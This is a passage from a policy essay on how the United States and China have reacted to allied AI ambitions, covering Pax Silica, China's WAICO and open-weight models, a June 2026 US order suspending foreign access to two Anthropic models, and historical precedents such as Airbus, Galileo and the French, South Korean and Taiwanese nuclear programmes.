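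The foreign ministry used familiar language against the related American groupings on critical minerals, which supply the raw materials for chips. It opposed "exclusive blocs" in February 2026 and "small-circle" rules in March, the latter according to Global Times' *China calls for keeping global critical mineral supply chains safe, stable* (2026). In August reporters asked it about a draft American letter telling partners to choose between Pax Silica and China's rival organisation. ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports Lin's reply that China did not want camps in AI and that each country could choose partners according to its own needs. He also called for respect for countries' digital sovereignty. In practice the reply supports governments that want to belong to both groupings, which the American letter would have made difficult.

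China does not appear to have punished any country for signing the Pax Silica declaration. It did impose new export controls on Japan, a signatory, in 2026, and China-US Focus describes how they exposed Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths. But that dispute began with remarks by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, about defending Taiwan. It resembles the dispute over THAAD, in which Beijing acted over military security, more than the one over Chip 4.

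Chinese scholars have discussed Pax Silica in more detail than officials have. On 26 February 2026 the Global Times website published *美国试图拉下一道冷战式“硅幕”* ("The US tries to lower a Cold War-style 'silicon curtain'"), a discussion between Li, Zhang and Liu, researchers at three state institutes. Li Zheng, of an institute linked to China's security ministry, argues that Washington has moved from blocking particular technologies to organising the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to data centres. He still counts Chip 4 as the inner core of this system, though the group's record suggests it is less active than that. He thinks China now risks having to pay more to compete under rules that others have written, as well as being cut off, so he recommends more foreign partners and more influence over technical standards.

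Zhang Weiwei, of the foreign ministry's institute, argues that members of Pax Silica will give up their resources to strengthen the United States, and warns developing countries of a new form of dependence. Liu Weidong, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the barrier will leak, because the American and Chinese economies are far more entangled than the American and Soviet economies were. None of the three recommends punishing the members. They write for a domestic audience and do not set policy, but their advice to compete for partners fits what the government has done since.

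### WAICO

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its aim under the agreement is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi presented it as a response to the call of the "Global South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

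China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. None of these eight is likely to join an allied AI pole. The article also reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year among all of them, which is modest by the standards of AI spending.

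In PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, calls the organisation China's answer to Pax Silica. It may serve that purpose now, but Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, five months before Washington launched Pax Silica. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who attended the organisation's launch, traced it back to an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. China had likewise started work on BeiDou before the event that supposedly provoked it.

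Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race* describes Pax Silica as a coalition for chips, minerals, energy and computing, and WAICO as one for rules and cooperation. WAICO could therefore attract governments that mainly want training and a say in writing the rules. But it cannot supply Nvidia chips, and Canada or Japan would find little in it to replace a joint computing programme.

### Open-weight models as a rival offer

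China's more serious offer to middle powers is its open-weight models. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable ones, and anyone can run them for the cost of the hardware and electricity. They did this largely for commercial reasons, to win users abroad who might not trust or pay for a Chinese service, but the government has since made the models part of its diplomacy. In February 2025, after US Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit about authoritarian regimes' use of AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China supported open-source AI and wider access to it (LaPresse, 2025).

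In July 2026 China's state broadcaster asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about an article in The Economist that called China's open-source AI a trap. Lin said that China opposed "technological blockade" and was ready to share its experience, but he did not address the risks of relying on Chinese models (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

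The commerce ministry argued the point more aggressively on 27 July, after American officials accused Chinese companies of improper distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) and raised the possibility of sanctions. The ministry called this "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), it added that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. China has gained allies inside the United States by publishing models that foreign companies come to rely on, much as Airbus did by buying American parts.

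Free Chinese models weaken the financial case for an allied AI pole more than any Chinese threat could. A finance minister can reasonably ask what Leicht's $500 billion would buy if a free Chinese model is only some months behind the frontier. They also meet part of the political demand, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that runs on a country's own machines.

Downloadable Chinese models do not meet all of the need for an allied pole. A downloaded model gives its user no say over the next version, which its developer may delay or keep private. It may carry political censorship or flaws that are hard to find by testing. Using it also does not train the researchers and engineers a country would need to build a model itself. The pole's members could start from Chinese models and save some money, but they would then have to explain to Washington why an allied project relied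 on Chinese technology.

A Chinese academic made the commercial ambition explicit in June 2026. *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports the academic's argument that middle powers will keep depending on American or Chinese technology whatever they announce, and will be the "core markets" in the contest between the two countries. The academic concludes that Beijing should use the opening Trump has given it to make Chinese products "indispensable" to the middle powers. The article appeared a week after the EU published its package and Canada announced an AI strategy worth C$2.3 billion, less than half a per cent of Leicht's estimate. The scepticism about European and Canadian plans is reasonable at that level of spending.

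The advice is one academic's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's support for digital sovereignty, since a country that cannot do without Chinese products still depends on a foreign supplier. The advice is also poorly suited to open-weight models. China can withhold rare earths because buyers need a new shipment every few months, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep it, modify it and later replace it with someone else's. To become indispensable, Chinese companies would have to sell things that customers cannot copy, such as chips, cloud services or private versions of their best models.

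## Washington and allied AI capacity: Pax Silica and the model cut-off of June 2026

Washington offers middle powers a place in its supply chain, through Pax Silica, and the use of models that stay on American companies' machines, while China mostly offers them weaker models that they can download and keep. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreigners' access to two of the American models for eighteen days. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica during the cut-off.

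### What Pax Silica's members sign and receive

Seven governments signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Canada and the EU attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

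The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about two pages long and is not binding. Its signatories encourage partnerships across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models", and intend to cooperate in keeping sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the wrong hands. In return, they promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They presumably had China in mind when they agreed on "reducing excessive dependencies", but the phrase could equally describe dependence on an American model, and the text does not forbid members from building their own.

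In June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

The practical benefits of membership are modest so far. Washington offers members a "concierge" service for exports, joint investment opportunities, and a training programme with Stanford University. It has also promised up to $50 million for a system to speed AI-related cargo through customs, starting in Panama. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would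 be one two-thousandth of Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier project. These benefits make it easier to trade with American companies, but none gives a member computing power or a model under its own control.

Membership nevertheless grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India signed in February, sooner than the Carnegie Endowment had expected, and Sweden followed in March. The EU joined in June, after French resistance. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

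On 15 November ten of the members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that three more European countries were expected to sign within days. Most of the likely members of an allied AI pole therefore already belong to the American grouping.

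| Possible member of a pole | Joined Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | December 2025 | Signed on 15 November 2026 |
| Sweden | March 2026 | Expected to sign soon after |
| Germany, Netherlands | June 2026 | Expected to sign soon after |
| European Union | June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Canada | Guest at the launch; still outside in summer 2026 | Not among the first ten |

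### Helberg's case against national AI stacks

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, argues that national AI stacks duplicate what already exists. A stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips to applications. On this view, allies who build their own spend scarce money copying American products when they could add something the network lacks.

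Helberg made a harsher version of the case in Brussels in April 2026. According to Nextgov's *State official to EU*, he said Europe was building a technological lag that would "take a generation to undo", and blamed its regulations. He called the Digital Markets Act "the biggest point of friction" between the two sides, and hoped that talks on economic security would bring more European countries into Pax Silica. He was more diplomatic at the group's June summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) quotes him on how to build trusted AI, secure supply chains and share the gains: "no country can answer those questions alone". He also pointed to Israel and the UAE, which have built technology sectors on American products, as evidence that the scheme does not serve only American interests.

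The State Department made the same objection to Galileo in 2002. Helberg's case is stronger on cost, because keeping up with the AI frontier is far more expensive than launching thirty satellites, and a country that only wants to use a good model would waste money by training another. But the Europeans wanted Galileo in case they lost GPS, so they needed it to duplicate what GPS did. Helberg's argument therefore depends on allies being able to count on American AI, and they temporarily lost access to some of it within two months of his Brussels speech.

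### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. These were Fable 5, its newest public model, released only days earlier, and Mythos 5, a sibling model kept under tighter control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

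Americans could legally have kept using the two models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could help someone find weaknesses in software. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had given it nothing in writing to answer.

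The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order presumably covered the institute's foreign staff too, since Anthropic mentions no exception for allies.

### The limits on GPT-5.6 and the return of the models

On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. No American administration had made such a request before a launch. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order for a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, but officials had not yet worked out the framework's standards.

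OpenAI complied. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic had received. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it also complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners". The limit on Anthropic's models was based on nationality, but access to GPT-5.6 depended on government approval, so an American company without approval was no better placed than a French one.

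Both restrictions ended within weeks. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, under a separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which had added further cybersecurity safeguards during the talks, began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

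The Commerce Department's testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

### How allied governments responded

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reacted within two days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that this can happen with "overreliance on certain models" and that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Grenada Chronicle reports that at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, but called the limits a "bad thing" and the American reaction in some respects "strictly nationalist".

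Politicians who agree on little else called for European AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) mentions Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party; Jordan Bardella of the French far right; and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. In South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, the broadcaster SBS asked in a headline whether the United States saw its allies as enemies. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) described the agitation among US allies.

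The European Commission was much milder. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the problem a shared one, according to The Decoder. Thirteen days after the order, with both models still unavailable in Europe, the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, which it said would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. It had published its own sovereignty package three weeks earlier and evidently saw no contradiction. No allied government appears to have retaliated.

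Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally, and so not the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared since the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. He thinks it may have been a legitimate response to a cybersecurity problem or a disproportionate one. Washington lifted the order quickly, which supports his view, and there is no sign that officials had allied AI projects in mind.

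The order's use of nationality is harder to defend, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The Commerce Department probably used export law because that let it act immediately. The motive makes little practical difference to allied customers, since a bank in Frankfurt loses the model either way. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute for Foreign Relations told The Edge Singapore that the decision "materialises a risk that had been on everyone's mind".

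Brookings argues that the order also undermined the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims to spread American models, hardware and standards around the world, and fed ambitions for AI sovereignty abroad. That is a plausible account of the politics, but it is less clear how much spending the order has prompted, because the EU's package and Canada's AI strategy both came before it.

### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

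On 14 August Reuters described an undated State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (The Next Web) quotes the draft as saying that joining Pax Silica is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that members should not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft also contains the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026), countries that hedge would lose their place in the American group.

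The target was China's WAICO. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had alarmed Washington by joining both groups. An American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear "you can't have it both ways". But the draft does not name China, so its wording could cover other projects.

An allied AI pole would fall under that wording only if it were duplicative and its expectations conflicted with Washington's. Helberg's argument about national stacks already implies that it would be duplicative. Whether its expectations conflicted would depend on its rules. A pole that trained a model on Nvidia chips, followed American export controls and sold its services on the open market would conflict with very little in Pax Silica. One that reserved government contracts for its members, or admitted Chinese companies, would give American officials a much better argument that it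 conflicted.

Washington's conduct suggests it does not read its own terms so broadly. It accepted the EU three weeks after the Commission proposed keeping American cloud companies out of some public contracts. Japan and South Korea have stayed in good standing while funding their own models. The wording is therefore better seen as a tool that a future administration could use against an allied AI pole than as a sign that this one plans to.

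It is also uncertain whether any government received the letter. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it, and the State Department declined to comment. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described it as unsent on 17 August. No report that it was sent seems to have appeared by early December, though diplomats could have delivered the message privately. If the letter was sent, Canada would have had less to lose than most, because it had not joined the group and so could not be expelled from it.

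### Protection through integration, or one-sided dependence

Anton Leicht regards integration with the American supply chain as the allies' best protection. American data centres need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory chips. The more the American industry relies on such inputs, the more Washington would hurt itself by cutting off their suppliers. An ally that left the supply chain to build a weaker copy of it would give up some of its influence over Washington, at great expense.

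Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks the resulting dependence is one-sided. One reason to agree is that an American cut-off takes effect faster. Washington stopped foreign access to Fable 5 in one evening, whereas if Seoul withheld memory chips, American companies would have trouble expanding their data centres over the following months but could keep running their existing models. The allies' assets are also unevenly spread. The Netherlands makes machines that nobody else can, while Canada has no comparable product to withhold from the AI industry. Any ally that did withhold its product would also lose export sales.

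The June order supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading. Japan, South Korea and Britain had been in Pax Silica from its first day, but membership evidently did not exempt their citizens, who lost access on the same terms as everyone else's. When Mythos 5 began to return, American organisations got it first.

But Leicht's argument has not really been tested. No ally threatened to withhold anything in June, and talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended the dispute before one might have. The allies also kept receiving chips, which would matter more to an allied pole than access to finished models. Integration may well protect them better against a long, deliberate embargo, when both sides have time to weigh the consequences, than against an official who acts suddenly.

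The two positions lead to different advice only if a country has to choose between them, and Japan and South Korea have not chosen. They sell essential inputs to the American industry and belong to Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, but they also finance domestic models that they can still run when access to American models stops. How useful those domestic models are depends on how far they lag behind the American ones.

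### Reactions visible so far

Washington does not seem to have responded publicly to the Canada-EU alliance in the five weeks after its launch. This may mean very little, since the alliance's only firm AI commitment is shared access to European supercomputers. American officials have also been busier with the Airbus loan, digital fines and steel.

The national programmes in Asia provide a longer record of US reactions. South Korea's government chose five teams to build sovereign models in August 2025, and that October Nvidia announced it would supply more than 250,000 chips to the government and companies there. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that Tokyo planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model. Washington does not appear to have objected to either programme, and it welcomed both countries into Pax Silica. The administration could have made Nvidia's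 sales difficult but chose to encourage them.

Washington's main reaction to allied AI capacity itself has been to ignore it. Pax Silica is the nearest thing to absorption, but Washington built it to reduce dependence on China, before there was an allied pole to absorb. It also does only part of what a pole would do, because it gives no member shared control of a frontier model. It could still have the effect of absorption if finance ministers conclude that membership in the American group is good enough and costs almost nothing.

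Washington's visible obstruction has mostly concerned issues peripheral to allied AI capacity, through tariff threats over European digital rules and the campaign against data sovereignty laws. The draft letter would extend this obstruction to membership of rival groups, if Washington sent it and applied it to allies. The June order did allies more immediate harm than any of these, but it was not a reaction to anything they had built, and it strengthened their case for building their own AI capacity.

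There is no good evidence that allied AI efforts have led the United States to accelerate its own. No American official or laboratory appears to have cited one as a reason to go faster, and the competitor they name is China. In June the administration was holding American models back. In 1983 the Fifth Generation project helped DARPA win money because Congress believed that Japan might succeed. Helberg and Puzder, by contrast, tell audiences that Europe is too far behind to catch up alone, which gives Europeans a reason to join the American network but would be a very poor argument for a larger American budget.

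## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

Washington has mostly ignored allied AI capacity so far, as it mostly ignored Airbus for eight years. This similarity could mislead, because the earlier projects differed in what they threatened and how much they needed from the superpower. The table compares them on both points and adds four nuclear and space programmes, whose history follows.

| Project and reacting power | What the power stood to lose | Military interest | Dependence on its inputs | Unity of members | Reactions in order |
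|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear force, US | Control of nuclear decisions in the alliance | Central | Moderate: large computers | One government | Obstruct, negotiate, then help in secret |
| European satellites and rockets, US | A near-monopoly of satellite communications | Yes: rockets resemble missiles | High until Ariane flew | Low; Britain doubted | Obstruct, offer to absorb, obstruct |
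| South Korean nuclear weapons, US | Regional stability, limits on nuclear weapons | Central | Very high: protection, reactor finance | One government | Obstruct until it stopped |
| Taiwanese nuclear weapons, US | The same | Central | Very high: protection | One government | Obstruct until it stopped |
| Airbus, US | Boeing's sales | Slight | High: engines and parts | High | Ignore, negotiate, obstruct, negotiate |
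| Fifth Generation, US | A future lead in computing | Indirect | Low | One government | Accelerate weakly |
| Japanese memory chips, US | Sales | Some | Low, apart from the US market | One government | Negotiate, obstruct, accelerate |
| FS-X fighter, US | Possible sales | Yes | High: engine, protection | One government | Absorb, then reopen the terms |
| Galileo, US | Receiver sales, freedom to jam signals | Yes | Low | Moderate | Accelerate slightly, obstruct, negotiate |
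| European digital and defence rules, US | Revenue and contracts | Some | High: cloud services | Low | Negotiate and obstruct by turns |
| Allied AI efforts, US | Little so far | Possible | Very high: chips | Low | Mostly ignore |
| Airbus, China | Nothing; it gained a supplier | Slight | Low, apart from orders | High | Bandwagon |
| Galileo, China | Little; it hoped for technology | Yes | Low | Moderate | Bandwagon, then perhaps accelerate |
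| Chip 4, China | Korean memory supplies | Indirect | High: sales and factories | Low | Threaten through the press, then ignore |
| Allied chip controls, China | Chipmaking machines | Yes | High: rare metals | Moderate | Obstruct by export licence |

### When the superpowers acted and how far they got

In the commercial cases, both powers mostly reacted only after they had lost something, as Washington did over Japanese memory chips and Beijing did over chipmaking machines. European satellites are an exception, because Washington began protecting its position in 1965, before Europe had a communications satellite to sell.

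The two powers moved much earlier where a military interest was involved. Washington intervened over Galileo and the FS-X before either had flown, and Beijing began to punish South Korea over THAAD before the missile batteries were working.

A military interest helps to explain when a superpower acts, but dependence explains more about how much it achieves. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan relied on American protection, and all three gave in. France relied on it less and kept its nuclear weapons. The EU moved Galileo's signal but kept the system. Unity among partners seems to matter less than either factor, since South Korea and Taiwan were acting alone and still gave in.

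The cases are few, and the allies that most needed American protection were often building the things that worried Washington most. Some tempting lessons each rest on a single case. Only the FS-X shows Washington absorbing an allied project, and only SEMATECH, the chip consortium, is a fairly clear case of acceleration.

### Projects that Washington stopped

Airbus and Galileo are famous partly because they survived. Studying only projects that survived would suggest that American opposition fades, so it is important to check this against the projects that Washington treated as security threats.

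South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. Park doubted American promises, much as some allies now doubt their access to American AI. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) shows from declassified cables that Washington learned in late 1974 of Seoul's negotiations to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The American ambassador advised a "direct, early, and firm" approach.

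Washington went to the other suppliers before it confronted Seoul. Canada was selling South Korea a reactor and used the sale to press for ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea ratified in April 1975. A French official said there was little money in plants like the one France was selling Seoul, and that France would accept a cancellation if its company was compensated. Seoul refused to cancel that September but had dropped the plant by early 1976. Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had dealt a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) reports that South Korea's next government closed the remaining nuclear weapons and missile institutes in 1982.

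Taiwan held out longer. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how it tried hard to resist US pressure even though it was so dependent on the United States. The nuclear weapons programme ended only in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist informed on it and the United States smuggled him out. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that Taiwan stopped building a secret plutonium plant, and *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (The Diplomat, 2019) reports that it gave up its heavy water.

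Washington has also helped end conventional weapons projects. In August 1987 the Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11 to cancel the Lavi, a fighter that the United States had largely paid for but had come to oppose.

### France, from refusal to secret help

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. In April 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* committed the US government to oppose new nuclear forces, except those assigned to NATO. Washington evidently objected to French control of the weapons as well as to their existence.

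The US government then had to decide what to withhold from France. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk wanted to deliver 63 kilograms of enriched uranium that France had requested under a 1959 agreement, because refusing would barely have slowed the French and would have looked like breaking a promise. He saw no such political harm in refusing two computers, because no agreement between the governments covered them. According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), Washington refused an export licence in May 1965 for the large computers that France's atomic energy commission wanted. A compromise in October 1966 allowed such machines for the commission's civil work but not for weapons, and France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

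President Nixon reversed the policy in secret after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes American help with French missiles, which Nixon and Kissinger thought would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. Kissinger also meant to ration the help and exploit French rivalry with Britain to "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". None of the six reactions quite fits this case, because Washington supported the French project, as a bandwagoning power would, but used that support to prevent a larger European one.

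By 1976, Kissinger was arguing for the sale of an advanced computer to French weapons designers, because refusing might slow them but would not stop them (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*).

### Whether advanced AI is a security matter

Washington has treated the same technology as civil in Japan but military in South Korea. According to APLN's *The Long Saga of Nuclear 'Vortex Politics' in Korea*, South Korean officials had expected Washington to accept their plutonium plant because Japan was already building one. Washington had evidence that South Korea wanted a bomb but nothing comparable for Japan, and after some argument it let the Japanese plant operate.

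AI is harder to classify than plutonium. In October 1975 an American official told the South Korean ambassador that the French plant might yield 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. Nobody can state a threshold that simple for a computing cluster, because the same cluster might train a translation system one month and a model that finds software flaws the next. No treaty prohibits building advanced AI either, and far more of the demand for AI than for plutonium is civil.

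The European rockets of the 1970s seem a closer precedent than airliners or bombs. A rocket that launches communications satellites can, with some changes, carry a warhead, and can also take business from an American company. Washington now treats allies' chips and clusters as ordinary commerce, but its order of June 2026 treated foreigners' use of two American models as a security matter. Officials could extend that reasoning to an allied model that was equally good at breaking into computers. Early obstruction therefore becomes more likely as a pole approaches the frontier, and promises of fair trade would do little to prevent it.

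### Symphonie and Ariane

In the 1960s Washington wanted one global system of communications satellites, run by an organisation called Intelsat in which an American company held 61% of the votes. In 1968 France and West Germany asked NASA to launch Symphonie, their two experimental communications satellites. NASA agreed on the condition that the satellites remain experimental. Symphonie's directors concluded that the United States would never launch a European satellite that competed commercially.

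Washington also tried to absorb the European effort. In 1969 NASA's administrator offered Europe a part in the programme that produced the Space Shuttle, hoping Europe would give up its own unreliable rocket. Europe would have had to contribute at least about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what it expected to spend on its own rocket. The Europeans abandoned the old rocket in April 1973 but approved a new one, Ariane, that July. France and West Germany still had to accept the American condition in 1974 to get Symphonie into orbit.

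Ariane first flew in December 1979. By early 1984 it had succeeded in six of eight missions and had launched a satellite for Intelsat itself, according to NZPA-AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans*. Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, credited Symphonie with contributing to the decision to build Ariane, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. This source is a company history, and France had other reasons to want its own rocket, but the American condition clearly strengthened the case for building one.

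Washington's refusal of computers to France in 1965 had a much weaker result. France started a national computer programme, the Plan Calcul, at the end of 1966. *Plan Calcul* (2022) presents it as an instrument of national independence, but Mounier-Kuhn notes that the programme aimed at mid-range business machines and had only vague plans for a large computer. France therefore never replaced the kind of computer Washington had refused. Control Data, the American maker of the fastest machines, eventually had 32 computers in France.

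Denial probably helped Ariane more because the task stayed much the same while Europe worked on it. A satellite needed the same orbit in 1979 as in 1973, but a computer that was fast in 1965 was slow a few years later. Advanced chips are much more like the computer because they also fall behind quickly.

### Chips and what the allies could withhold

Even a well-funded allied project such as Japan's Noetra depends heavily on American hardware. Noetra is a private company with government support that will build models for robots and factories. IDC's *A Sovereignty Built on Dependence* (2026) puts the whole programme at ¥1 trillion. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that Noetra's cluster would use 27,500 of its Rubin graphics processors and 13,750 of its central processors. Nvidia will supply all the hardware, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. Leicht's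 plan for an allied frontier project needs about 3 million Nvidia chips of the previous generation, more than a hundred times the number of graphics processors planned for Noetra.

Brookings expects Washington to have several ways to apply pressure, including licence conditions on advanced chips and stricter rules on how customers use rented ones. The allies could respond by restricting supplies they control, such as lithography machines and memory chips. Neither a ban on new chips nor an allied embargo would stop machines that are already running, so the two sides would be more evenly matched than they were in June 2026.

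The allies' leverage is weaker than it looks, though. American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, and the most advanced Dutch machines use a light source developed in San Diego. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of retaliating, perhaps on behalf of a laboratory in Paris or Toronto. Washington could also delay an export licence for six months, which would badly hurt an AI project but hardly justify a lithography embargo. The allies' leverage makes a complete ban on chips unlikely, but it protects them much less against delays and conditions.

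A binding supply agreement between governments might help. Rusk distinguished between uranium, which had been promised, and computers, which had not, and this suggests that officials are more reluctant to break a commitment than to refuse a sale. The Pax Silica declaration contains no such commitment.

Washington can also more easily ignore a pole that depends on American technology, since it could still obstruct the project later. A pole that needs American licences would have trouble admitting Chinese partners, so China is less likely to bandwagon than it was with Galileo.

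### Months instead of decades

Airbus and Washington took 22 years to reach their 1992 agreement, and Ariane needed more than six years to get from approval to first flight. AI changes too quickly for timelines this long. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, although the horizons themselves were less certain.

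Noetra announced its cluster in July 2026 and plans to run it from June 2028, according to IDC's Japanese edition. If the trend continued over those 23 months, the horizon would double 6.4 times (23 ÷ 3.6) and grow about 84-fold. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the growth between about 55-fold and 140-fold. A project that buys the best chips available can therefore still finish its cluster under very different conditions from those it planned for.

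The leaders may also be increasing their lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version because the evidence could help other developers, so allied researchers lack know-how as well as chips.

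This makes Washington less likely to respond to a pole by accelerating, because American companies are already racing each other and China. It also makes Washington more likely to ignore the pole while it lags. If Washington decided to obstruct the pole, it would probably use export controls, which work much faster than a Section 301 case. Officials who believed that a lead of a few months was decisive might also move from ignoring a pole to obstructing it without the long bargaining that saved Airbus and Galileo.

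### Companies and presidents

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments ran GPS and the nuclear programmes. Companies can make selective denial awkward even in weapons work. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, written in 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger that IBM was protesting because officials had told it not to sell computers to French weapons designers, and a rival had then taken an order. They suggested approving one large machine and letting France choose the maker. Kissinger rejected the suggestion but proposed something similar the following year.

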